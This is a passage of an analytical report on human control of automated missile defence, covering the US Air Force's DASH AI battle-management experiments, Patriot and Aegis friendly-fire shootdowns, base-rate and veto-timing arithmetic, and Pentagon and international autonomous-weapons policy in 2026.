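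Guetlein has said that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and more automated as a threat grows. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who would decide that the threat had grown, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the change. They suggest Israel's civil defence warnings as a model, because a radar detection can set off an alarm within seconds under rules that people wrote and rehearsed beforehand. The warnings are a useful model for rehearsing rules in advance, but launching an interceptor by mistake can destroy an aircraft, which is worse than sending people to shelters unnecessarily.

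### The DASH experiments

The best public evidence on AI and battle management comes from a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each experiment, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for one part of the command process, and military battle managers try them in a simulated conflict.

| Experiment | Task | Speed | Errors |
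|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, spring 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Seven times faster with the tools | On a par with people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon for a target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | On a par with people; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draft whole courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97% valid; people 48% |
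| MASH, May 2026 | Three of these tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, according to one participant | Not published |

In DASH-1, the battle managers first worked through a scenario without the new tools, then a similar one with them. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the tools also produced three times as many valid solutions. Comparing the same kind of crew with and without AI is sensible, but the crews always used the tools second, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

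DASH-2 is the experiment closest to interceptor assignment. Its simulated weapons included THAAD batteries and Navy destroyers, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, which would take 50 minutes to read at 10 seconds each. The ranking is the useful part, because the operator may only have time to look at the first few.

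The published speeds for DASH-2 don't agree. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the machines were 16 times faster than people. Major General Robert Claude said the machines took eight seconds to produce 10 plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this was 400 times faster per plan. Either figure is a large gain, but the difference shows how much the result depends on what the Air Force was timing.

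Accounts of the plans' quality also differ. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the tools as about as accurate as humans, while Claude said that not all the plans were viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a tool choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A hurried operator could easily miss that error because the plan would otherwise look normal.

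The most striking result came from DASH-3, where 97% of the best tool's plans were judged viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Ohlund gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, which people, unlike the software, forgot under pressure. The winning tool's developers had also converted all of the material into a form the tool could use.

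The 97% is the score of the best tool, chosen after the test, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. The human score of 48% probably reflects the unfamiliar task as much as any general human weakness. None of the tools was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is also one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

The Air Force then began to join the steps together. In MASH, tools from different companies identified objects, matched weapons to them and drafted courses of action, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Errors can build up across these steps. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. The May experiment could have measured this build-up, which the earlier ones could not, but the published account gives no error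 rates. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) also gives none and concentrates on cooperation between the Air Force and Space Force.

### From air campaigns to missile defence

The DASH results don't apply directly to missile defence, mainly because the experiments compared AI with people who needed 10 to 20 minutes to make a plan. A missile defence crew never has that long and already relies on software to rank threats and recommend engagements. A fair test would compare a learned tool with a good conventional assignment program on the same missiles and interceptors, but none of the published DASH results does this.

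Planning an air campaign also differs from assigning interceptors because the planner has to combine aircraft, fuel, jamming and intelligence, often with no single measure of success. Interceptor assignment has fewer choices and a clear formula, which suits conventional software well. The equivalent of using the infrared weapon in cloud would be firing a THAAD interceptor at a glider below 40 km, and one hand-written rule can prevent that by setting the hit chance to zero.

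*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), an older master's project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, looked at missile defence directly. It divided the time before a missile's arrival among the steps of an engagement, and simulated human decisions when there was plenty of time, AI assistance when there was less, and full automation when there was very little. It left multiple engagements and better data on human decision times to future work, so it doesn't test how well AI would divide interceptors among several missiles.

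The DASH tools could be more useful in the hours before an attack. They did well at tasks such as processing unfamiliar documents and proposing many options, and much of that work resembles deciding where to put batteries or how to reorganise a defence after losing a radar. Staff could also run thousands of simulated attacks overnight with different damage values and show the commander which targets each set of values would leave undefended.

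## What went wrong when air defences fired at the wrong aircraft?

Assignment software will send an interceptor at an airliner if an earlier step has labelled the airliner a missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after classifying both as missiles. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, and the software's definition of a missile was broad enough to include a descending jet. The F/A-18 was flying near a false missile track created by radar interference. In the other well-documented cases, people themselves decided to fire because they misinterpreted accurate data or relied on faulty data.

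### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space, where almost everything coming down would have been part of an attack, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

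The Army's original guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, engagements with ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for operators to take part in every step, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley argues that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. It had just begun its descent when the interceptor hit it at about 5.5 km, killing both crew members. The main public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

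The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, flying straight at the battery. The system sent the object a coded IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence after about a minute, as the rules of engagement allowed.

The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and because it sent no identification signal. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground during the invasion, so there were few if any real anti-radiation missiles to detect. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that testers had already found that Patriot could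 mistake aircraft for these missiles, but that nobody corrected the fault or added it to operators' training.

The Tornado didn't respond because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the jet responded to any query during the mission. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board considered this a contributory factor, though the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled every mode.

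The crew had very little information beyond its own radar. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could communicate with headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board considered that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

A delay would probably have prevented the shot, because the board expected the software to reclassify the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Mislabelling the jet as a missile also made the deadline seem closer than it was. FlightGlobal gives the range of the shot as 25 km, which a jet flying at an assumed 250 metres per second would cover in 100 seconds and a missile at 800 metres per second in 31.

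The board's summary says the crew launched the missile but does not say which mode the battery was in. Hawley writes that after the accident, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, which suggests that automatic mode was already normal practice.

The American and British inquiries emphasised different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them concerning Patriot or its crew. The findings are compatible, but the British list explains more because an IFF failure alone does not make a jet look like a missile.

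### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot battery near Karbala in central Iraq reported a missile to its command centre, which recorded it as one. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the fighting also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, according to the Central Command findings described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The interceptors hit a Navy jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his carrier.

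The published findings did not explain how three groups of people could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. Hawley says they were looking at a false track, which the Army later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding adds that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track. The second battery's report was therefore much weaker confirmation than it seemed. Two independent radars that each produce a false missile once in 1,000 cases would both do so only once in a million, but if the radars cause the error in each other, two reports may be no better than one.

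According to The Washington Post, the command centre ordered two missiles launched, but Hawley writes that the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready" and only meant to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its hit-to-kill interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted meeting point, found no missile there, and homed in on the F/A-18.

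Hawley's version is probably closer to what happened. He says an Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for failing to stop the engagement after launch, which would be an odd charge against someone who had ordered it. He is not impartial, though, since he had warned the Army about automated air defence in 1992 and presents the accidents as proof that he was right. None of these accounts gives the number of seconds the crews had.

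The standby rule was a response to the Tornado accident. Commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired, but this human check depended on the launcher staying on standby, so an ordinary preparatory order could remove it.

After the second accident, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that approval would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more Iraqi missiles arrived, so the restriction did no harm that time.

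### When most alarms are false

In Iraq, there were many friendly aircraft in the sky and very few enemy missiles. Even a very accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms in such conditions. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one, and the software correctly identifies every hostile track but misclassifies one friendly track in 1,000. It raises four false alarms for each real one, so only one alarm in five is correct.

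In general, if the software detects a share *d* of hostile tracks and misclassifies a share *f* of friendly ones, and there are *r* friendly tracks for each hostile one, then:

share of alarms that are real = *d*/(*d* + *rf*)

| Friendly tracks per hostile track | Friendly tracks misclassified | Alarms that are real, with perfect detection |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20% |
| 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 71% |
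| 4,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 96% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |

The last row is close to Safeguard's situation. Software that could reasonably fire by itself under those conditions would raise false alarms four times out of five in the first row. For 99% of its alarms to be real when friendly tracks outnumber hostile ones 4,000 to one, it could misclassify only about one friendly track in 400,000.

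The ratio of 4,000 to one comes from Defense Science Board (2005), which summarises a Pentagon advisory committee's classified review of Patriot's performance. The committee compared 41,000 coalition sorties with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. That is nearly 4,600 to one, but the ratio depends on what counts as a threat. Another six Iraqi missiles were not engaged because they were heading for places that did not need defending, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Including them lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to one.

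A single sortie could also produce several tracks, because Patriot had about 60 batteries in the region and several could observe the same aircraft. The committee therefore put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions.

Patriot's actual record was much better than one correct alarm in five. It fired at nine real missiles and two friendly jets, so 18% of its engagements were mistakes. (Ding gives 25% because he includes an incident in which an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him.) Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of one in 20,500, which would be excellent in most other uses of classification. The software's own error rate may have been higher, since crews could have rejected false alarms that never became public.

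A missing IFF reply is also weaker evidence of a hostile aircraft than it appears. Suppose there is one hostile aircraft for every 4,000 friendly ones, and 2% of the friendly ones fail to answer. Then 80 friendly aircraft are silent, and a silent track has only about a 1 in 81 chance of being hostile. The committee found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot combined silence with the flight path, which is much better than using silence alone, but a friendly jet with a broken transponder can still look hostile on both when it descends to land.

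### Vincennes and Flight 752

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew, who were investigating reports of attacks by Iranian speedboats, believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to Ding, the decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

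The official US investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had supplied accurate data. The data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

Ding describes two possible reasons for this error. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number to match the one used by another ship, then assigned the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received the altitude of a descending plane. Alternatively, an operator may have read out the airliner's distance, which falls steadily as an aircraft approaches, instead of its altitude.

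The display made either mistake harder to notice. It showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, says he argued unsuccessfully for a direct indicator. Ding concludes that the way the Navy bought and developed the software made the crew likely to fail, whereas the Navy's investigation put most of the blame on the crew. Ding is persuasive about the display, but nobody can show that the extra indicator would have changed the captain's mind while he was also fighting speedboats.

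The crew that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 had far less time. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit fired two missiles at the airliner soon after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force said that the operator had taken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. The commander may have exaggerated how little time there was, because his own organisation had fired the missiles.

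Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the unit had changed position without realigning its radar with north, which left its directions wrong by more than 100 degrees. This error leaves an aircraft's distance, height and speed correct but rotates its position and course around the radar. With an error of 105 degrees, an airliner 10 km away appears about 16 km from its true position, and its path doesn't look like a normal departure from the airport. The operator was required to get approval before firing, but the authority found that he had fired without it, and the equipment did not prevent him from doing so.

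### Shootings since 2024

In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles* reports that the crew mistook the two jets for cruise missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's 152-page investigation found a rapid series of mistakes after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

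Several sources of information failed around the same time. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists a fault in the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, another in the radar of an early-warning aircraft, and a helicopter landing that reduced the ship's own radar coverage. As a result, the jets appeared as "unknown". The operators were also changing shifts and did not understand the plan for the aircraft's return. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the ships had just spent several hours fighting off drones and anti-ship missiles.

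Even so, Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reported that the investigators found the commanding officer's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given what he knew. The base rate supports their conclusion, because when a carrier's jets are due back, an unknown aircraft flying towards the carrier is quite likely to be one of them, though an officer can't infer this without knowing the schedule.

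Much less is known about the three American F-15Es that Kuwaiti air defences shot down on 1 March 2026. Ryan, in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, quotes US Central Command as saying that the shooting was a mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that Congressional Research Service data also list the losses as friendly fire. This classification does not show whether software, a rushed crew or an identification fault was responsible. Central Command said it was investigating the cause.

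### Automation, haste or missing identification?

| Aircraft | What the crew believed it was | Time | Main fault in the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 (1988) | A descending F-14 | About four minutes | Accurate altitude, but no sign of whether it was rising or falling |
| Tornado (2003) | An anti-radiation missile | About one minute | Broad classification criteria and no IFF reply |
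| F/A-18, Iraq (2003) | A ballistic missile | Not published | False track from radar interference |
| Flight 752 (2020) | A cruise missile | Ten seconds, according to Iran | Misaligned radar |
| F/A-18, Red Sea (2024) | A cruise missile | About five minutes for the whole incident | Failed IFF and reduced radar coverage |

Automation contributed most to the loss of the F/A-18 in Iraq. The system created the missile track and then fired when a launcher became ready, apparently before anyone intended it to fire. A working IFF would probably not have saved the pilot, because the operators did not think they were looking at an aircraft.

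The Tornado accident is harder to classify. The board found that an IFF reply would have prevented the engagement and that a delay in firing probably would have too. Narrower criteria might also have kept the missile symbol off the screen. It makes little sense to call the accident a failure of the machine alone or the crew alone, because a change to either could have prevented it.

Missing identification data mattered most in the Red Sea, although the commander could still have held his fire. Haste is clearest with Flight 752, if the ten-second figure is roughly right, but a correctly aligned radar would have made the operator's decision much easier. The Vincennes is the best example of human error, because the correct altitude was available throughout. Its crew had one of the longest decision times but did not know which readings to doubt, so a few extra minutes do not guarantee a better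 decision.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have prevented many of the errors, since they had too little time and information to overrule the software. Hawley goes further and considers reliable human supervision of such a system an unreasonable expectation. (Experiments on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, bear on this too.)

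The accidents suggest that a second person helps mainly when they have different information. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly tracks for every hostile one, and one friendly track in 1,000 is misclassified as hostile. Only 20% of alarms are then real. A second check that rejects nine out of ten false alarms raises that share to 71%, but if the second person sees only the same false track, the share stays at 20%. For this reason, involving the command centre added little protection for the F/A-18. A working data link, however, might well have saved the Tornado.

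The Army changed its training after 2003 and now teaches operators to question Patriot's classifications. It also added further oversight before a launch. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### What carries over to machine learning

None of these systems used modern machine learning. They classified targets using hand-written rules, such as Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A trained network might do better by combining more clues, such as an aircraft's take-off point, assigned route and return schedule. In the Red Sea, software could have warned the crew that the unknown aircraft were probably friendly, if somebody had supplied it with the jets' return schedule.

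The base-rate problem applies to networks as well as rules, and training can make it harder to notice. Engineers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of each type of example, because otherwise it would see very few hostile ones. Suppose a network trained this way gives a track a 99.9% chance of being hostile, and that this is accurate for its training data. Those are odds of 999 to 1. If real friendly tracks outnumber hostile ones by 4,000 to 1, the odds fall to 999 to 4,000, and the true chance is about 20%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the real ratio, but in a war it changes from day to day. A correction set for a quiet day could make the software too slow to recognise a mass attack.

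A network is also harder to investigate. The British board could examine Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad. With a network, investigators would have to test it on many similar flights to find out which features of the Tornado's descent had led to the wrong label. If every battery ran the same network, they would probably all misclassify the same track, so agreement between them would again be weak confirmation.

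Hypersonic missiles are easier to tell from aircraft than slower missiles are, so a rule that allowed automatic fire only above Mach 5 would exclude practically every genuine aircraft track. That rule would have protected the Tornado but perhaps not the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile, and a false track can have any speed. A commander could guard against false tracks by requiring confirmation from an infrared satellite before allowing automatic fire, since interference between two radars produces no heat for the satellite to detect.

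## What can a person still do in the time available?

A person has time to examine one hypersonic missile with some care, but not twenty at once. In the worked example, the defender has 179 seconds between detecting a glider and the last useful launch. If twenty gliders arrive together, the operator has about nine seconds for each, including the time it takes to notice the alert and give the order. A veto over individual shots often protects less than it seems to. In a large attack, people can keep control mainly by approving whole groups of targets or by setting the conditions for automatic fire beforehand.

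### Nine seconds per missile

An operator who approves a shot has to notice the alert, understand what it shows and act on it. Noticing and acting take a fairly fixed time, so any shortage reduces the time for understanding. Suppose the software needs 20 seconds to build a reliable track and propose an interceptor, the operator needs 2 seconds to notice the proposal, and giving the order takes 3. If *n* missiles arrive together and one operator deals with them in turn, the time left to understand each one is:

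(*B* − 20)/*n* − 5

where *B* is the time budget in seconds.

| Missiles arriving together | Local radar, one shot (179 s) | Local radar, time kept for a second shot (117 s) | Track from launch, one shot (693 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 s | 92 s | 668 s |
| 5 | 27 s | 14 s | 130 s |
| 10 | 11 s | 5 s | 62 s |
| 20 | 3 s | None | 29 s |

Three seconds is enough to read a label on a screen, but not to ask another unit whether it sees the same object. In a large attack, better sensors give people far more time than faster software does. Cutting the software's processing time from 20 seconds to 10 would give the operator facing 20 missiles half a second more for each, while tracking the gliders from launch would add about 26 seconds for each.

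More operators also help. Four people with five missiles each would have 27 seconds per missile, if they divide the targets without confusion and all four have authority to fire. They may lack that authority when a defence combines weapons from several services. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, reports Colonel John Ohlund's point that Air Force battle managers prepare information about space and cyber actions but have no authority to carry them out. A 30-second call for permission would use a sixth of the 179 seconds.

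The spacing of the missiles matters as much as their number. If one glider crosses the radar horizon every 30 seconds, each has its own 179-second window, and an operator who needs 12 seconds per decision can keep up indefinitely. An attacker who knows this will try to make the missiles arrive together.

Manufacturers sometimes promise both extreme speed and full human control. *Rebalancing Hypersonic Advantage* (Binsanqoor, 2025) describes a defence in which AI ranks hundreds of simultaneous tracks while people validate or override its recommendations in real time. Binsanqoor works for EDGE, an arms manufacturer in the United Arab Emirates, and the article contains no test data. In its example, a missile covers 500 km in about five minutes. Divided among 200 tracks, five minutes allows 1.5 seconds for each, before subtracting the interceptor's flight time. Binsanqoor also suggests that people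 define the engagement rules and priorities while software applies them, which is much more workable.

### Four ways to divide the decision

| Design | What the person decides | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every shot | Whether each interceptor may launch | Approval comes too late, or the operator approves without checking |
| Supervision with a veto | Which automatic launches to stop | A mistaken launch goes ahead before anyone stops it |
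| Approval of a raid or zone | Whether to engage a whole group of tracks | The group includes something that should not be there |
| Rules set in advance | The conditions under which the system fires | A case arises that the rules' authors did not foresee |

Having an operator approve every shot gives the most control when there is only one missile, but it protects least against a large attack. An operator who takes 12 seconds per missile can deal with only 13 out of 20 before the deadline, so no interceptor is fired at the other seven. Approving faster would avoid this, but past a certain speed the operator is no longer judging each shot. Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires approval for every shot, and it remains a sensible setting when missiles arrive one at a time and many friendly aircraft are flying.

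When the operator has a veto, the system fires unless the operator stops it, so a slow response doesn't let missiles through. Patriot's automatic mode is the standard example. The operator can concentrate on the doubtful tracks instead of dealing with every one. If software marks 2 of 20 tracks as doubtful, the operator can divide the 159 seconds that remain after the track is built between those two. But this depends on the software correctly identifying the doubtful tracks. The false missile track that led to the loss of the American F/A-18 in Iraq appeared on the screen as a missile, with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

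A commander who approves engagement of a whole raid makes one decision about all 20 missiles, with about two and a half minutes to consider it. That is enough time to check whether satellites detected launches, whether the tracks began in enemy territory and whether any friendly aircraft are nearby. But one wrong label can go unnoticed in a long list. If each label is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 is wrong. The commander can reduce that risk by approving only tracks above a certain speed, or only those in airspace closed to friendly flights.

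Rules set in advance need no human time during the attack. Aegis can fire automatically at tracks that match conditions its crew has entered. Patriot's automatic mode also depends on such conditions, so a single system can combine advance rules with a human veto. People can debate the rules for months and test them on thousands of simulated attacks, giving them far more thought than anyone can give a single shot. But nobody can list every situation beforehand. For example, a descending Tornado jet met Patriot's preset criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

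For a large hypersonic attack, the best choice is probably for a person to approve engaging the whole raid under rules written earlier, and to keep the veto for tracks that don't fit. For a single missile, approving every shot is better. The same battery may therefore need both arrangements, and its crew must always know which one is in force.

### When is a veto real?

The designers of an automatic system choose how long the supervisor has to stop it. In the worked example, software with a reliable track after 20 seconds could fire at once, leaving the supervisor only the option of destroying the interceptor in flight, if the interceptor allows that. If it instead showed a countdown and fired at the last useful moment, the supervisor would have 159 seconds. To keep time for a second shot, it would have to fire after 97 seconds. The label "on the loop" therefore covers systems that leave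 a person anything from no time to more than two and a half minutes to prevent a launch.

Besides time, the supervisor needs some information that the software did not use, as the friendly-fire cases showed. The supervisor also needs a control that stops the launch without further steps, and permission to use it on suspicion alone. Someone who expects punishment for letting a missile through, but none for following the machine, has a strong reason not to intervene.

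Automation bias can make a veto ineffective even when it meets all these conditions. The better the software, the less practice its supervisors get at finding errors. Suppose the software recommends firing ten times a day and is wrong once in 1,000 times. An operator would see a bad recommendation about once every 100 days, and a colleague who never checked anything would be right 99.9% of the time. Both would learn on the job to see checking as a waste of effort.

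The chance that a veto stops a mistaken launch is roughly the chance that the supervisor checks the bad recommendation, multiplied by the chance that the check reveals the error in time. If a supervisor with two minutes checks 80% of the time and finds 90% of the errors, the veto stops 72% of mistaken launches. If a supervisor with five seconds checks 30% of the time and finds half of the errors, it stops 15%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the safety a supervisor adds can vary with the time available.

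An armed force can test whether a crew's veto works by inserting false tracks into exercises without warning and counting how many the crew stops. The veto is useful if the crew stops 18 out of 20 and nominal if it stops two. With so few trials, though, a crew that stops 18 could have a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The result will probably overstate how well the crew would do in combat, because people in an exercise expect tricks. The Air Force's DASH experiments measured the speed and validity of plans, not how often a hurried operator rejects an invalid one.

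Hawley thinks people cannot reliably supervise such a system. He is probably right when there are 20 gliders and the person has only a radar screen, but he is too pessimistic when there is a single glider and the person has a two-minute countdown and a satellite picture to compare with the radar.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

The main American policy on these designs is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 version and requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense.

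Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

Missile defence has an exemption from this review. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that select and engage materiel targets (objects, not people) for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The system must be defending a staffed installation or a crewed platform such as a ship. A Patriot battery guarding an airbase clearly qualifies, as does Aegis protecting its own destroyer. The weapon does not have to be at the installation it defends, as long as the two are networked.

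The exempt systems must still meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing against an adaptive enemy, a display that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The display on the Vincennes, which gave an aircraft's altitude without showing whether it was climbing, would be hard to defend under that standard. A weapon must also keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or get an operator's input. An interceptor in its last seconds has no time to get that input, so it has to stop. The interceptor that hit the F/A-18 in Iraq found no missile at the meeting point and searched for another target, which designers who took this requirement seriously would not allow.

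However, the exemption sets no minimum time for the supervisor. Systems with a two-minute countdown and a two-second countdown can both count as operator-supervised, as long as a person is watching and has some way to stop them. The exemption also weakens a safeguard that matters for machine learning. A weapon that went through senior review needs another review if its algorithms change enough to fall outside the original approval. A supervised local defence system never needed senior review, so its developers could apparently replace a hand-written classifier with a trained network with only the ordinary approval process.

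Golden Dome fits the exemption less well. Interceptors in orbit that protect a whole country are hard to describe as "local defense", and a city is not obviously an "installation". A promise to keep people in the loop in peacetime would not remove the need for review either, because the directive explicitly requires senior approval for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. On a plain reading, the orbital interceptors would need the three officials' approval, though the Pentagon interprets its own directive and can rewrite it.

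### Revisions in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order of 5 June on AI in national security, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the text every year. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what it changed.

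The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That definition could allow any of the four designs. It would even cover a system whose mistakes people could correct only after the first interceptor had hit something.

Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in a letter to the defence secretary that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also said an opponent might manipulate a poorly tested weapon into causing such an accident, to get the host country to restrict American bases or flights. An attack on a Patriot battery abroad could plausibly have this aim, and the attacker would only have to make a friendly aircraft look hostile.

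The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of these rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an engagement, and a fail-safe mechanism for manual control. Systems would also have to record how they selected targets. According to the article, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, and the draft's requirements are meant to define it.

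The draft's repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses may be its most useful part for judging vetoes, because it could show how often supervisors stop bad engagements outside exercises. Manual control would be less useful in a large attack, because it brings back the three seconds per missile. The draft gives much of the testing to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds.

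Other Pentagon documents anticipate more automation. The military revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The report says the doctrine now anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The doctrine mentions a need for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

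That assurance is hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode unless "AI" excludes hand-written rules, which it may well do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the official definitions need updating, partly because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The type of software does not determine whether a person controls firing.

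### The talks in Geneva

International negotiators call a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human approval, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026). This definition includes some air defences that contain no AI. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about whether to add specific rules and whether those rules should be binding.

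On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts had agreed on possible elements of the instrument before the conference.

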